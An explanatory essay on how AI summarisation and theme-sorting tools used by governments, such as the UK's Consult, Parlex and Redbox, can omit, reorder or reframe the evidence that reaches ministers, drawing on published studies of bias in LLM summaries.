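# How AI summaries, rankings and briefings shape what decision-makers know

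## From the full record to the decision-maker's desk

Ministers and senior officials often make decisions based on documents they have not read. The full material behind a public decision is its *deliberative record*, which includes consultation submissions, parliamentary speeches, interviews, minutes and evidence. The decision-maker usually sees a summary of it, a ranked list of themes or a briefing of a few pages. A *filter* is any person or system that determines which parts of the record reach the decision-maker, in what order and in what words. People used to do this filtering, but in the past few years governments have handed a growing part of it to *large language models* (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write summaries, sort documents and answer questions.

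The volume of material sent to government makes some kind of filter unavoidable. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for officials, estimates in *Building better government* that central government receives around 23 million answers to consultation questions a year. Analysing them by hand takes about 75,000 working days and costs about £20 million. Each analyst therefore handles roughly 300 answers a day, spending about a minute and a half on each. The Independent Water Commission's 2025 call for evidence on the water sector in England and Wales alone drew more than 50,000 responses, according to i.AI's *Insights*. A minister who read those at the analysts' pace for an hour every evening would need more than three years to finish. Meanwhile, Parliament adds some 500 pages of debate to its record each day.

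### The people who filtered first

Clerks took the minutes and chose what counted as a conclusion. Analysts read the consultation responses. UK departments usually paid outside consultants and analysts to do this, and it could take months, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service*. Policy officials turned the results into advice. The private office, the small team of civil servants around a minister, then decided what the minister saw that evening and what could wait.

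In their book *Organizations* (1958), the American organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described *uncertainty absorption*, in which somebody draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. Suppose an analyst has read 400 letters from farmers and thinks, with some misgivings, that they lean towards a new scheme. The analyst writes that farmers favour the scheme. The head of the unit, who has not seen the letters, writes that the sector supports it. The minister who reads that sentence sees no sign of the misgivings, and can judge the inference only by how far he or she trusts the people who made it. March and Simon concluded that whoever turns evidence into a conclusion has a good deal of influence over the organisation, whatever their rank.

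Organisations need uncertainty absorption, because without it the minister would have to go back to the 50,000 responses. But the people who do it are under pressures of their own. Davis (2014) argues in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts* that psychological influences intrude at every step of intelligence analysts' work: when they reach a judgement, agree it with colleagues, satisfy the norms of their organisation and convey the result to policy officials.

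Sometimes evidence never reaches decision-makers at all. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls an April 2022 directive in which the UK Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". She presumes that the people who made the decision had not read the sixty years of relevant research on how labels affect people leaving prison. Gilbert, who was i.AI's director in 2024, advocates the new AI tools. She concedes that she could find no clean causal study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending, but objects that nobody weighed the research openly, a failure in which AI played no part.

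### Six stages and one letter

Between the record and the decision lie six stages: collecting, sorting, condensing, wording, reading and deciding. An invented example shows what can go wrong at each. A transport department consults on a new ferry timetable, and Anna Reid, who drives patients to hospital from a small island, writes in:

> I support the new summer timetable. In winter, dropping the 6.40 boat would make three of my patients miss dialysis twice a week. If the 8.10 boat carried vehicles, the problem would go away.

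Any single stage can do the damage, so assume each time that the letter came through the earlier ones intact.

*Collecting* determines what enters the record. The department's online form limits comments to 140 characters, which is enough for Reid's first two sentences but not for her remedy.

*Sorting* puts responses into groups and ranks the groups. An analyst or a program files the letter under "supports the timetable" because it opens that way, or files it correctly under "access to healthcare", a theme only nine people raised. That theme ranks twenty-third, and the briefing covers only the top ten.

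*Condensing* replaces many letters with a paragraph: most respondents supported the timetable, and some had concerns about winter sailings. Both statements are true, but neither mentions the patients.

A summary can include a point but change how important it seems through its *wording*. For example, "would make three of my patients miss dialysis" might become "could affect some patients' travel to appointments". This is a *framing shift*, a change in tone or emphasis between source and summary that can occur without a false statement.

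*Reading* is the part the minister does. The first page puts public support at 78%, the sentence about dialysis is in an annex, and the minister has ten minutes before the next meeting.

*Deciding* is the step where the minister weighs what they have read, or fails to. The minister remembers the sentence about dialysis but signs, assuming that officials have dealt with it because no recommendation mentions it. Reid would also lose if the minister read the whole letter, thought about it, and approved the timetable anyway, but only then would someone have decided against her.

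Software can now take part in all six steps. A transcription tool shapes what the record of a meeting contains, a second program sorts the material, and a third condenses it. An official then asks a chatbot to tidy the wording, and the minister asks a chatbot for the main points. As in the chain March and Simon described, each step works from the conclusions of the one before, but fewer people are involved.

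### Terms for what gets lost

An *extractive* summary copies sentences from the source. An extractive summary of Reid's letter might be "I support the new summer timetable", which is accurate but badly misleading. An *abstractive* summary puts the content into new sentences, such as "An island driver backs the summer timetable but warns that patients will miss dialysis in winter." LLMs normally write abstractive summaries, which can give a fairer account in less space but can also state things that the source does not contain.

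Researchers measure the two kinds of failure separately. *Recall* is the share of what should have been included that was included. *Precision* is the share of what was included that is correct. Say that Reid's letter makes five points: she supports the summer timetable, she objects to the winter cut, three patients would miss dialysis, they would miss it twice a week, and vehicles on the 8.10 boat would solve the problem. A summary contains three statements: that she supports the summer timetable, that three patients would miss dialysis, and that she wants a larger boat. The last is wrong. Two of the five points survive, so recall (R) is 2/5. Two of the three statements are correct, so precision (P) is 2/3. The *F1 score* combines them:

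F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 2/3 × 2/5) / (2/3 + 2/5) = 1/2

F1 is convenient for comparing systems, but it doesn't show whether a summary mainly leaves points out or gets them wrong. If the two figures were swapped, so that precision was 2/5 and recall 2/3, F1 would still be 1/2, although most of what the minister read about the letter would be false. F1 also counts every point equally, so omitting "twice a week" lowers the score as much as omitting the dialysis.

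Readers are also subject to automation bias and anchoring. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an official who has read Reid's letter and remembers the warning still leaves the program's label "supports" in place. *Anchoring* is the tendency of a reader's final judgement to stay close to the first figure or judgement they saw. For example, a minister who starts from "78% support" judges the dialysis problem to be smaller than one who starts from the letter.

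### Which tools governments use

Britain's tools have changed quickly. In January 2025 the government announced a suite called Humphrey. Global Government Forum's *UK government's AI system 'Humphrey' set to review thousands of public consultations* (2025) lists its tools, including Consult for consultation responses, Parlex for parliamentary debates, Minute for meetings, and Redbox, a chatbot that officials used to summarise policy and prepare briefings. Redbox had been used by more than 6,000 people when i.AI announced its closure in October 2025, because departments now had commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the tax authority, HMRC, began that same month with 32,000 Copilot licences and planned 50,000 for 2026. The Department for Business and Trade kept its own offshoot of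 Redbox, now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a function that checks the argument and evidence in draft advice to ministers, and citations that link to the exact page of a source. Such citations can partly counter uncertainty absorption if somebody follows them, because they keep the evidence attached to the conclusion.

It is less clear whether Parlex is still in use. i.AI's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* advertised it as a way to gauge how Parliament might react to a policy "if it were debated tomorrow". Three users told i.AI that it cut the time needed to research one parliamentarian from 30–60 minutes to 1–3 minutes. In a written answer (Murray, 2025, in *Government*), Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, described it more modestly as a search and analysis tool for public parliamentary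 records, not a new forecasting system. The Cabinet Office and Downing Street received it in November 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Murray had told a parliamentary committee by letter that his department had closed Parlex and other internal pilots, several of which had been overtaken by newer, widely available platforms. Yet in July 2026 i.AI's own project list still showed Parlex with over 700 active users and did not mark it as retired, as it did Redbox. The minister's letter is the better evidence, and the list may be out of date. i.AI has also released software that lets ordinary LLMs search the parliamentary record, so this kind of research can continue without Parlex.

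i.AI reported in *Building better frontline services* that it had deployed Minute to 22 councils and to ministers' private offices. By September 2026, *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* listed the tool as closed to new departments and councils, while the housing and local government ministry worked on a version for all councils. The Ministry of Justice built its own tool on the same code, and probation staff used it to summarise more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, from interviews with mostly unnamed officials and advisers, that LLMs summarise ministers' briefings. He also reports that AI helped to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review.

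Parliaments elsewhere have turned to similar tools, mostly to cope with volume. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that, as of February 2026, the Italian Senate was using AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters. Italy's Chamber of Deputies was backing GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies was expanding Ulysses, which classifies legislative material, to include an internal chatbot and easier staff access to Claude, Gemini and GPT.

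Irish departments have been more cautious, particularly about using AI to write. In parliamentary answers that The Irish Times collected in April 2026, many ministers said that AI may not write official documents. Several of these departments allow it, or are testing it, for summarising and background research. A ban on AI writing does not restrict how a memo's author learns what the record contains.

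### When the minister asks the chatbot

Some ministers skip the chain and ask a model themselves. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told Stokel-Walker that he uses AI regularly, and journalists have used freedom of information law to obtain a British minister's ChatGPT logs. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, published in early 2025 by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, examines how this affects officials. Since the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, Britain's civil service has seen its job as advising, assisting and to some extent influencing ministers. Much of that influence lies in managing what reaches them and when. A minister who can ask an LLM about a new topic, as well as commissioning an official, no longer depends on what officials send.

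The institute thinks this could be very good, because better informed ministers can challenge their officials more effectively. For example, a minister could give a chatbot both the briefing and the responses behind it and ask what the briefing had missed. But ministers could also pick up superficial talking points on any subject and grow attached to them. Officials would then find it harder to give good advice, and private offices would be less able to put the important things first.

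The paper includes no observations of ministers using chatbots, so both halves of its argument are forecasts. They do not depend on Redbox, the paper's example, since Copilot and Gemini can do the same job. They also do not depend on how often models make mistakes, because even an accurate chatbot absorbs uncertainty. A minister can ask an official who disagreed and what the note left out, and the official will answer having read the material and with a reputation at stake, whereas a chatbot will answer with another summary.

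The institute has a related worry about officials who draft with LLMs. Policy advice involves trade-offs, and a model's first draft may implicitly favour some political principles over others. An official who does not check for this can send up a recommendation based on assumptions the minister would reject. Spotting it takes knowledge of the subject, which junior officials have traditionally gained by gathering and synthesising evidence. LLMs now do that work in seconds. The institute suggests that the civil service start by reserving some of these basic tasks for junior staff, though it accepts that this may be less efficient.

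## What language models leave out and change when they summarise

A model that summarises a debate can attribute a minister's promise to an opponent, or leave the opponent out, and every sentence may still look as if it came from the debate. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) measured both faults in summaries of European Parliament debates. They distinguish *inclusion bias*, the systematic omission of some contributors, from *hallucination bias*, the systematic misstatement or invention of what some contributors said.

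The researchers took 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006. They used debates this old because they needed an official English translation of each speech, and the Parliament stopped publishing translated transcripts after that term. Five models summarised the debates: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two small models that anyone can download, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarised every debate using each of four methods, once from the English translation and once from the original mix of languages, which makes 2,000 summaries.

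### Rebuilding a speech from its summary

Automatic scores usually compare the whole summary with the whole source. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences they share. BERTScore matches each word with the word closest in meaning in the other text, so "car" can match "vehicle". Cunningham and colleagues use an invented debate about office spending to show why neither score is enough. In it, John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The last column of the table gives Cunningham and colleagues' own measure.

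| Summary of the debate | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The swapped summary uses nearly the same words as the faithful one but puts them next to the wrong names, so a score that pools all the words penalises it only lightly. The paraphrase uses different words and comes last on both standard scores. A parliament that chose its software using these scores would prefer a tool that wrongly described Paul as a doughnut enthusiast to one that reported everybody fairly in different words.

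The speaker-by-speaker measure works like this:

1. A model summarises the debate.
2. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3, receives only the summary and a speaker's name. It writes down the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker.
3. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the original speech.
4. The average over all n speeches gives the score for the summary:

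average fidelity = (1/n) × Σ BERTScore(original speech, reconstructed speech)

If the summary never mentions Ringo, Qwen3 has nothing to rebuild and Ringo scores 0, even if the summary covers John and Paul perfectly. The two bad summaries now score below the paraphrase, as they should, but only slightly. The paraphrase still scores well below the faithful summary, so a low score can also mean that a model rewords freely.

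BERTScore's recall and precision components also separate the two kinds of bias, since low recall points to inclusion bias and low precision to hallucination bias. When a summary leaves out a speaker entirely, Cunningham and colleagues set recall to 0 and precision to 1, because a summary cannot misquote someone it doesn't mention.

Qwen3 could make mistakes of its own, so the researchers checked it in two ways. Four models reconstructed the same 147 speeches, and the scores correlated at 0.74 or more between every pair. Three experts also examined Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

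### Speakers in the middle

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores to show how fidelity depends on when somebody speaks. Their coefficients give the following predictions for summaries that a model writes in a single pass, with no special instructions:

| Model | First speaker | Halfway through | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
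| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With Sonnet 4, a member who speaks halfway through gets well under half the opening speaker's score. The two Claude models represent early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represent late ones best and omit many of those in the middle entirely. Only GPT-5 has no significant dip in the middle, though its scores fall slightly during the debate. The paper's abstract attributes the order effect to all the models, but its results do not support this.

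Some of this could be good judgement. Debates in the European Parliament often open with the member responsible for the report and the commissioner, who may deserve more room than the fifteenth speaker. The curves do not account for a speaker's role. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) avoids this problem by having Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise sets of three articles, one in favour, one neutral and one against, in all six possible orders. The summaries leaned towards whichever article came first.

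Summaries of other kinds of record also represent the middle less well than the beginning and end. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found this U-shaped pattern across six datasets of long documents. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, in *PoSum-Bench*, describe the same tendency in summaries of conversations. Their test for it includes formal meetings, the kind of material that Minute handles for British councils. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, in *Not Lost After All*, object that earlier studies of position relied heavily on matching words, which misses content that a summary rephrases. This objection applies less to Cunningham and colleagues, because BERTScore matches by meaning, but it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place of their scores.

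### Asking for equal attention, and working in stages

Cunningham and colleagues found that instructing models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on any model's order bias. With GPT-5, the instruction lowered the predicted score from 0.50 to 0.32 for the first speaker and from 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker halfway through. Its summaries treated speakers about as equally as before but represented all of them less well.

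The experiment does not establish why the instruction failed. A likely reason is that the instruction changes the stated aim but not the task. The model still has to draw on about 25 speeches at once, and models tend to use the middle of a long text less well than its beginning and end.

*Hierarchical summarising* breaks the task into stages. In the one-level version, the model first summarises each speech separately, under fixed headings for the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals and two or three quotations. It then combines these notes into a summary of the debate. The two-level version adds a step in between, in which the model writes separate summaries of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across all the speeches. It then merges those four summaries.

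When the model reads each speech alone, a speech's position cannot hurt it at that stage. The extra step matters because 25 sets of notes are still a long list. When Phi-4 combined them directly, in the one-level version, the bias grew worse. The predicted score for the last speaker rose to 0.55, while the score for the middle speaker stayed at 0.08. With two levels, Phi-4's predicted scores were almost equal, at 0.15, 0.15 and 0.13 for the first, middle and last speakers.

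For Sonnet 4, two levels raised the score halfway through from 0.17 to 0.26 and lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. Some of the gain therefore came at the expense of the people who used to do well. GPT-5 in a single pass still beat Sonnet 4 with two levels at every point in the debate, so a department might gain more from changing its model than from changing its method. (The comparison makes no allowance for the length of the summaries, and a longer one has room for more speakers.)

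### Language and party

Summarising in stages helped speakers of smaller languages much less. Cunningham and colleagues grouped the languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how much of each the models had seen in training. The summaries represented speakers of less common languages less faithfully, though language had a smaller effect than speaking order. In Phi-4 and Gemma 3, scores for mid-debate speeches were already so low that no language gap was visible. In the Claude models, speakers of languages other than English were clearly less faithfully represented, and summarising in stages had no evident benefit except for speakers of medium-resource languages in Haiku 4.5.

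The researchers had expected the gap to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it remained. One explanation they offer is that the Parliament's translators often worked through a third language, so some of the meaning was lost before any model processed the text. The gap may also come partly from the measure, which compares each English summary with the speech in its original language. Matching English with English is easier than matching English with Lithuanian, and there were few speeches in the rarest languages. The result is a good reason to check summaries of multilingual records, but it does not reliably show how much is lost from a Lithuanian member's speech.

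After allowing for speaking order, both Claude models also represented left-of-centre groups more fully than others. Phi-4 did so only in its hierarchical summaries. Its single-pass summaries left out too many speakers from every party for a pattern to show. The difference was mainly in recall. The summaries omitted more of what other groups said, but there was less sign that they added claims the speakers hadn't made. This inclusion bias is the harder kind of bias for an official to catch, because checking each sentence of the summary against the record would find no errors.

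Hierarchical summarising cannot be expected to fix these gaps. A model that handles Estonian poorly will still do so when it reads an Estonian speech alone, and one that tends to keep some arguments over others will still do so when it merges its partial summaries.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the tools officials use today. The debates are twenty years old, newer models have replaced all five, and nobody checked the fidelity scores themselves against human readers' judgements of the summaries. GPT-5's results suggest that the order effect may largely disappear in better models, but gaps that come from training data may last longer.

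### Whose speeches translate well

Multilingual bodies can lose information in translation, before anyone starts to summarise. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, compared how well models translate speeches by members of different groups in the European Parliament. They tested five models of up to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on 23,386 sentences from 2011. Each sentence was available in 21 languages, and the models translated between all 420 language pairs.

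Translation scores are not comparable between language pairs, so Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each pair, from worst translated (0 points) to best (7 points), and then averaged the points. If a model treated the groups alike, each would average 3.5. For Llama 3.1 70B, the centre-right European People's Party averaged 5.81 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the Socialists and Democrats 5.47 and the liberals 5.16. Members without a group averaged 2.40, and the radical left averaged 0.34, which means that it came last for most language pairs. The Greens averaged 1.06 on COMET but 3.81 on a measure based on shared word sequences.

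Rankings don't show the size of the gaps, which were often small. On that second measure, where 100 is an exact match with the official translation, the same model's translations into English averaged 39.8 for the radical left and 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats. A gap of this size would rarely change the meaning of a speech, but the gaps nearly always ran in the same direction. Lerner and Yvon also found that topic had a separate effect, and they want human judges to confirm the results before anybody acts on them.

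Their follow-up, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), looks for a cause. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words) the probability P, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

and a lower figure means that the model finds the text easier to predict. Lerner and Yvon compared parties' manifestos in ten languages, using a related measure that corrects for length. They ranked five families of parties from 0 (least predictable) to 4, so that equal treatment would give each family 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 and nationalist parties between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the model. The European Parliament groups whose speeches surprised the models most also tended to get the worst translations.

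The rankings hardly differed between the raw models and the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. The unevenness therefore seems to come from the text on which a model first trains, which a government buying a finished product cannot change. Hard-to-predict speeches plausibly fare worse in summaries too, but Lerner and Yvon tested only translation.

### Changes of tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured framing shifts in summaries of news interviews and Amazon product reviews. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a shift was counted whenever the two labels differed. They differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over all the models. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning of the source than to its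 middle.

The models behind these averages varied widely. The preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered four models and reported a lower rate of framing changes, 21.86%. Alessa and colleagues added two more after reviewers asked for newer models. On news interviews, the newer models changed the framing more often, Gemma 3 27B in 41.9% of summaries and Qwen3 4B in 45.9%, compared with 21.9% to 26.2% for the original four. All six were modest models that few governments would choose now.

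Most shifts were partial. In the preprint's interview results, the most common shift was from negative to neutral, in 8.9% to 13.1% of summaries, followed by neutral to negative. Less than 1% switched between positive and negative. In product reviews, the models mostly toned down praise. For a minister, the softening of complaints is probably the bigger concern. Anna Reid's warning about dialysis was softened in this way.

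The measure is crude because, as one reviewer noted in the paper's published reviews, it forces a single label on each text, although many texts mix good and bad points. A balanced summary of a mixed interview could count as a shift only because the labelling model gave the two texts different labels. The rates are best read as a sign that summaries often change the tone. In one experiment, such changes were enough to alter what readers said they would buy.

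The problem is also hard to correct. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, from warnings in the prompt to changes in how the model picks its words. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, some helped particular models in particular situations, but none worked everywhere, and some made the models less reliable in other ways. Developers may also have had little reason to look for the problem. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) observe in *Frame In, Frame Out* that the usual tests of summaries largely ignore framing, and they have built a framing benchmark from news articles.

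### Lost qualifiers

Evidence reviews have a related weakness, because a finding usually holds for certain people, at a certain dose, over a certain period. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether such limits survive. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes:

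- a claim about specific or counted people becomes a claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective");
- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense fact;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period. In another paper, researchers wrote that their findings had immediate implications for government communicators. Claude 2's summary turned this into advice that communicators should consider more formal designs. An official could easily turn that advice into a recommendation to a minister.

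The rates varied greatly between models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared how often summaries and the original abstracts contained a broad conclusion. When models were asked simply to summarise 100 medical abstracts, the rate was higher in the summaries by 69 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 45 for ChatGPT-4o, 26 for DeepSeek, 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences were not significant for any Claude model. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

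When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 points to 67, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a *temperature* of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and officials who use an ordinary chat window often cannot change it.

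Researchers and journalists exaggerate too, so the models' summaries need to be compared with ones written by people. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. Those specialists set a high standard, and a university press office might have done no better than the models. The measure is also strict, because it counts a change from "lowered" to "lowers" as a broader claim whether or not the evidence would justify it. Some of these changes would do a policy official no harm. Leaving out a dose or a patient group is more serious, and moves from specific to general claims were the most common change in the models for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown.

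### What newer models do

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested a later generation of models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material included very long documents, science articles and European Union legislation in 24 languages. People who did not know which summary was human-written ranked it above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

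On five-point scales, the human summaries scored between 0.17 and 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher for coherence. The best models' summaries read more smoothly but told the reader less, even though they were longer. When the five models judged the summaries, with none marking its own, they chose the human ones even more often than the human judges had.

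This is good evidence that omission did not end with the models of 2025, but it does not show that a department would get better summaries from people, because the human summaries were finished reference texts, not written by an analyst with a minute and a half for each consultation response. Liu and colleagues also did not compare speakers, parties or shifts in tone, so their results do not show whether the newer models have the biases that earlier studies found.

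*The summary that ate the caveat* describes a smaller and weaker test of lost detail. In March 2026, ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which HMRC has adopted, each summarised a historical source, and all of them left out the only woman who takes an active part in it. The trial used a single text, so it illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how often such omissions happen.

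### Rare but valuable views

The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that language models capture common views better than rare but valuable ones. If he is right, this is a serious problem for consultations. Officials can usually guess the common views before reading the responses. They consult the public partly to hear ideas they had not thought of, such as Anna Reid's suggestion that the 8.10 ferry should carry vehicles.

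The most direct support comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Respondents also reported whether they held a minority view. Every model's summaries represented the minority opinions less well than the rest. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI in public deliberation, but lists the faithful representation of minority views among the problems researchers still have to solve.

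But a proportionate summary would also score lower for minorities. If 900 people say that tariffs raise prices and five describe what a particular duty would do to their suppliers, a fair paragraph would be mostly about prices. The gap alone doesn't show that a human summariser would have represented the five better. Lazar's point is also about views that are valuable as well as rare, and none of these experiments scored opinions by their value to the person deciding.

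Models do not always favour what is most common. The centre-right was the largest group in the debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied, but the models that showed a party bias favoured the left. In Lerner and Yvon's perplexity results, Llama 3.1 70B predicted speeches by Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group, almost as well as those of the two largest groups, and clearly better than those of the much larger liberal group. Familiar phrasing may matter more than the number of people who hold a view. In that case, a rare point made in ordinary language has a fair chance of being included in a summary, and an unusual problem described in unusual words is most at risk of being left out.

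Software can also find rare opinions when asked. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used automatic outlier detection as a second way to identify the minority views. Summaries lose these opinions when they have room for only a few points, so a department could request the outliers as a separate list. An official would still have to read that list, and in a consultation with 50,000 responses, Reid's idea about the ferry would be listed among many complaints about the design of the form.

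## How sorting and ranking decide which views are seen

Before anyone summarises a large consultation, software may already have sorted the responses into themes and ranked them. Consult, a tool from the Incubator for AI (i.AI), is the best documented example because i.AI has published its code and several evaluations. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, i.AI is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027.

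### From responses to a ranked list

Consult handles each consultation question separately. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a chain of prompts to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With the human steps added, the process runs as follows:

1. *Proposing themes.* The model labels each response as for or against the proposal, then lists the topics in one batch of responses after another. Further prompts merge similar topics and reword them so that none takes a side. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
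2. *Reviewing themes.* Officials who know the policy look at the proposed themes, a longer list from before the final merging, and some example responses. They can merge, split, rename or add themes.
3. *Assigning responses.* The model goes through every response and attaches each approved theme that fits. A response can have several themes or none.
4. *Counting.* Consult adds up the responses under each theme.
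5. *Display.* A dashboard shows how often each theme appeared. Officials can filter the results and open the responses behind them.

The list of themes limits how responses can be sorted. If the ferry consultation's list includes "winter sailings" but not "access to healthcare", Anna Reid's letter about dialysis is counted as another complaint about winter sailings, however accurate the model is. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a similar tool, cites an experiment in which a model both devised the themes and assigned responses to them. Its best F1 score against human analysis was only 0.45, because every theme it missed in the first step led to more errors in the second.

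Themes also went missing in Consult's first live trial. The Scottish Government had asked how it should regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (*Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, Scottish Government). Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in *Consult Evaluation* that four officials reviewed the themes over several rounds. The officials knew which decisions lay ahead, so they split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic. They also found the work exhausting, partly because they could not edit the themes after signing them off.

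Reviewers then checked how Consult had labelled the responses. They used the label "Other", for a reason missing from the list, 793 times, while Consult had used it 47 times. Some of the 793 were slips, or a way of marking negative comments. But when reviewers went back to these responses, they found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were lost when it was cut to a manageable length. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", because they judged that the person had given a reason.

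### How well Consult matches people

i.AI calculates an F1 score for each response and then averages the scores. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. In the Scottish trial the average was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Only one person checked each response, so the trial could not show how often two people would have agreed. In an earlier i.AI evaluation, two reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other, slightly better than Consult did in Scotland.

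Consult was also tested on a larger set, the 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult had an F1 of 0.79 against one group of human reviewers and 0.82 against another. The two groups scored 0.74 against each other, so Consult agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Incubator for AI estimates that the usual methods cost up to £100,000 per consultation.

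Twenty-two hours is too short to read 50,000 responses, since it allows about 1.6 seconds for each. The Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. At that pace, the experts could have checked about 3,400.

The same announcement includes a comparison more favourable to Consult, which agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, because Consult had two chances to match in the 83% figure. If a third group of people matched each of the first two 55% of the time, and both at once 35% of the time, they would match at least one group 55 + 55 − 35 = 75% of the time without being any better at the job.

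Consult's lead over people also looks less secure in its third live evaluation, for the Department for Work and Pensions. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 answers about disability benefits and employment support, checked by 125 reviewers. Consult's agreement with a reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 for agreement between two reviewers. But the reviewers' score comes from the first phase of checking, and Consult's comes from the second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes.

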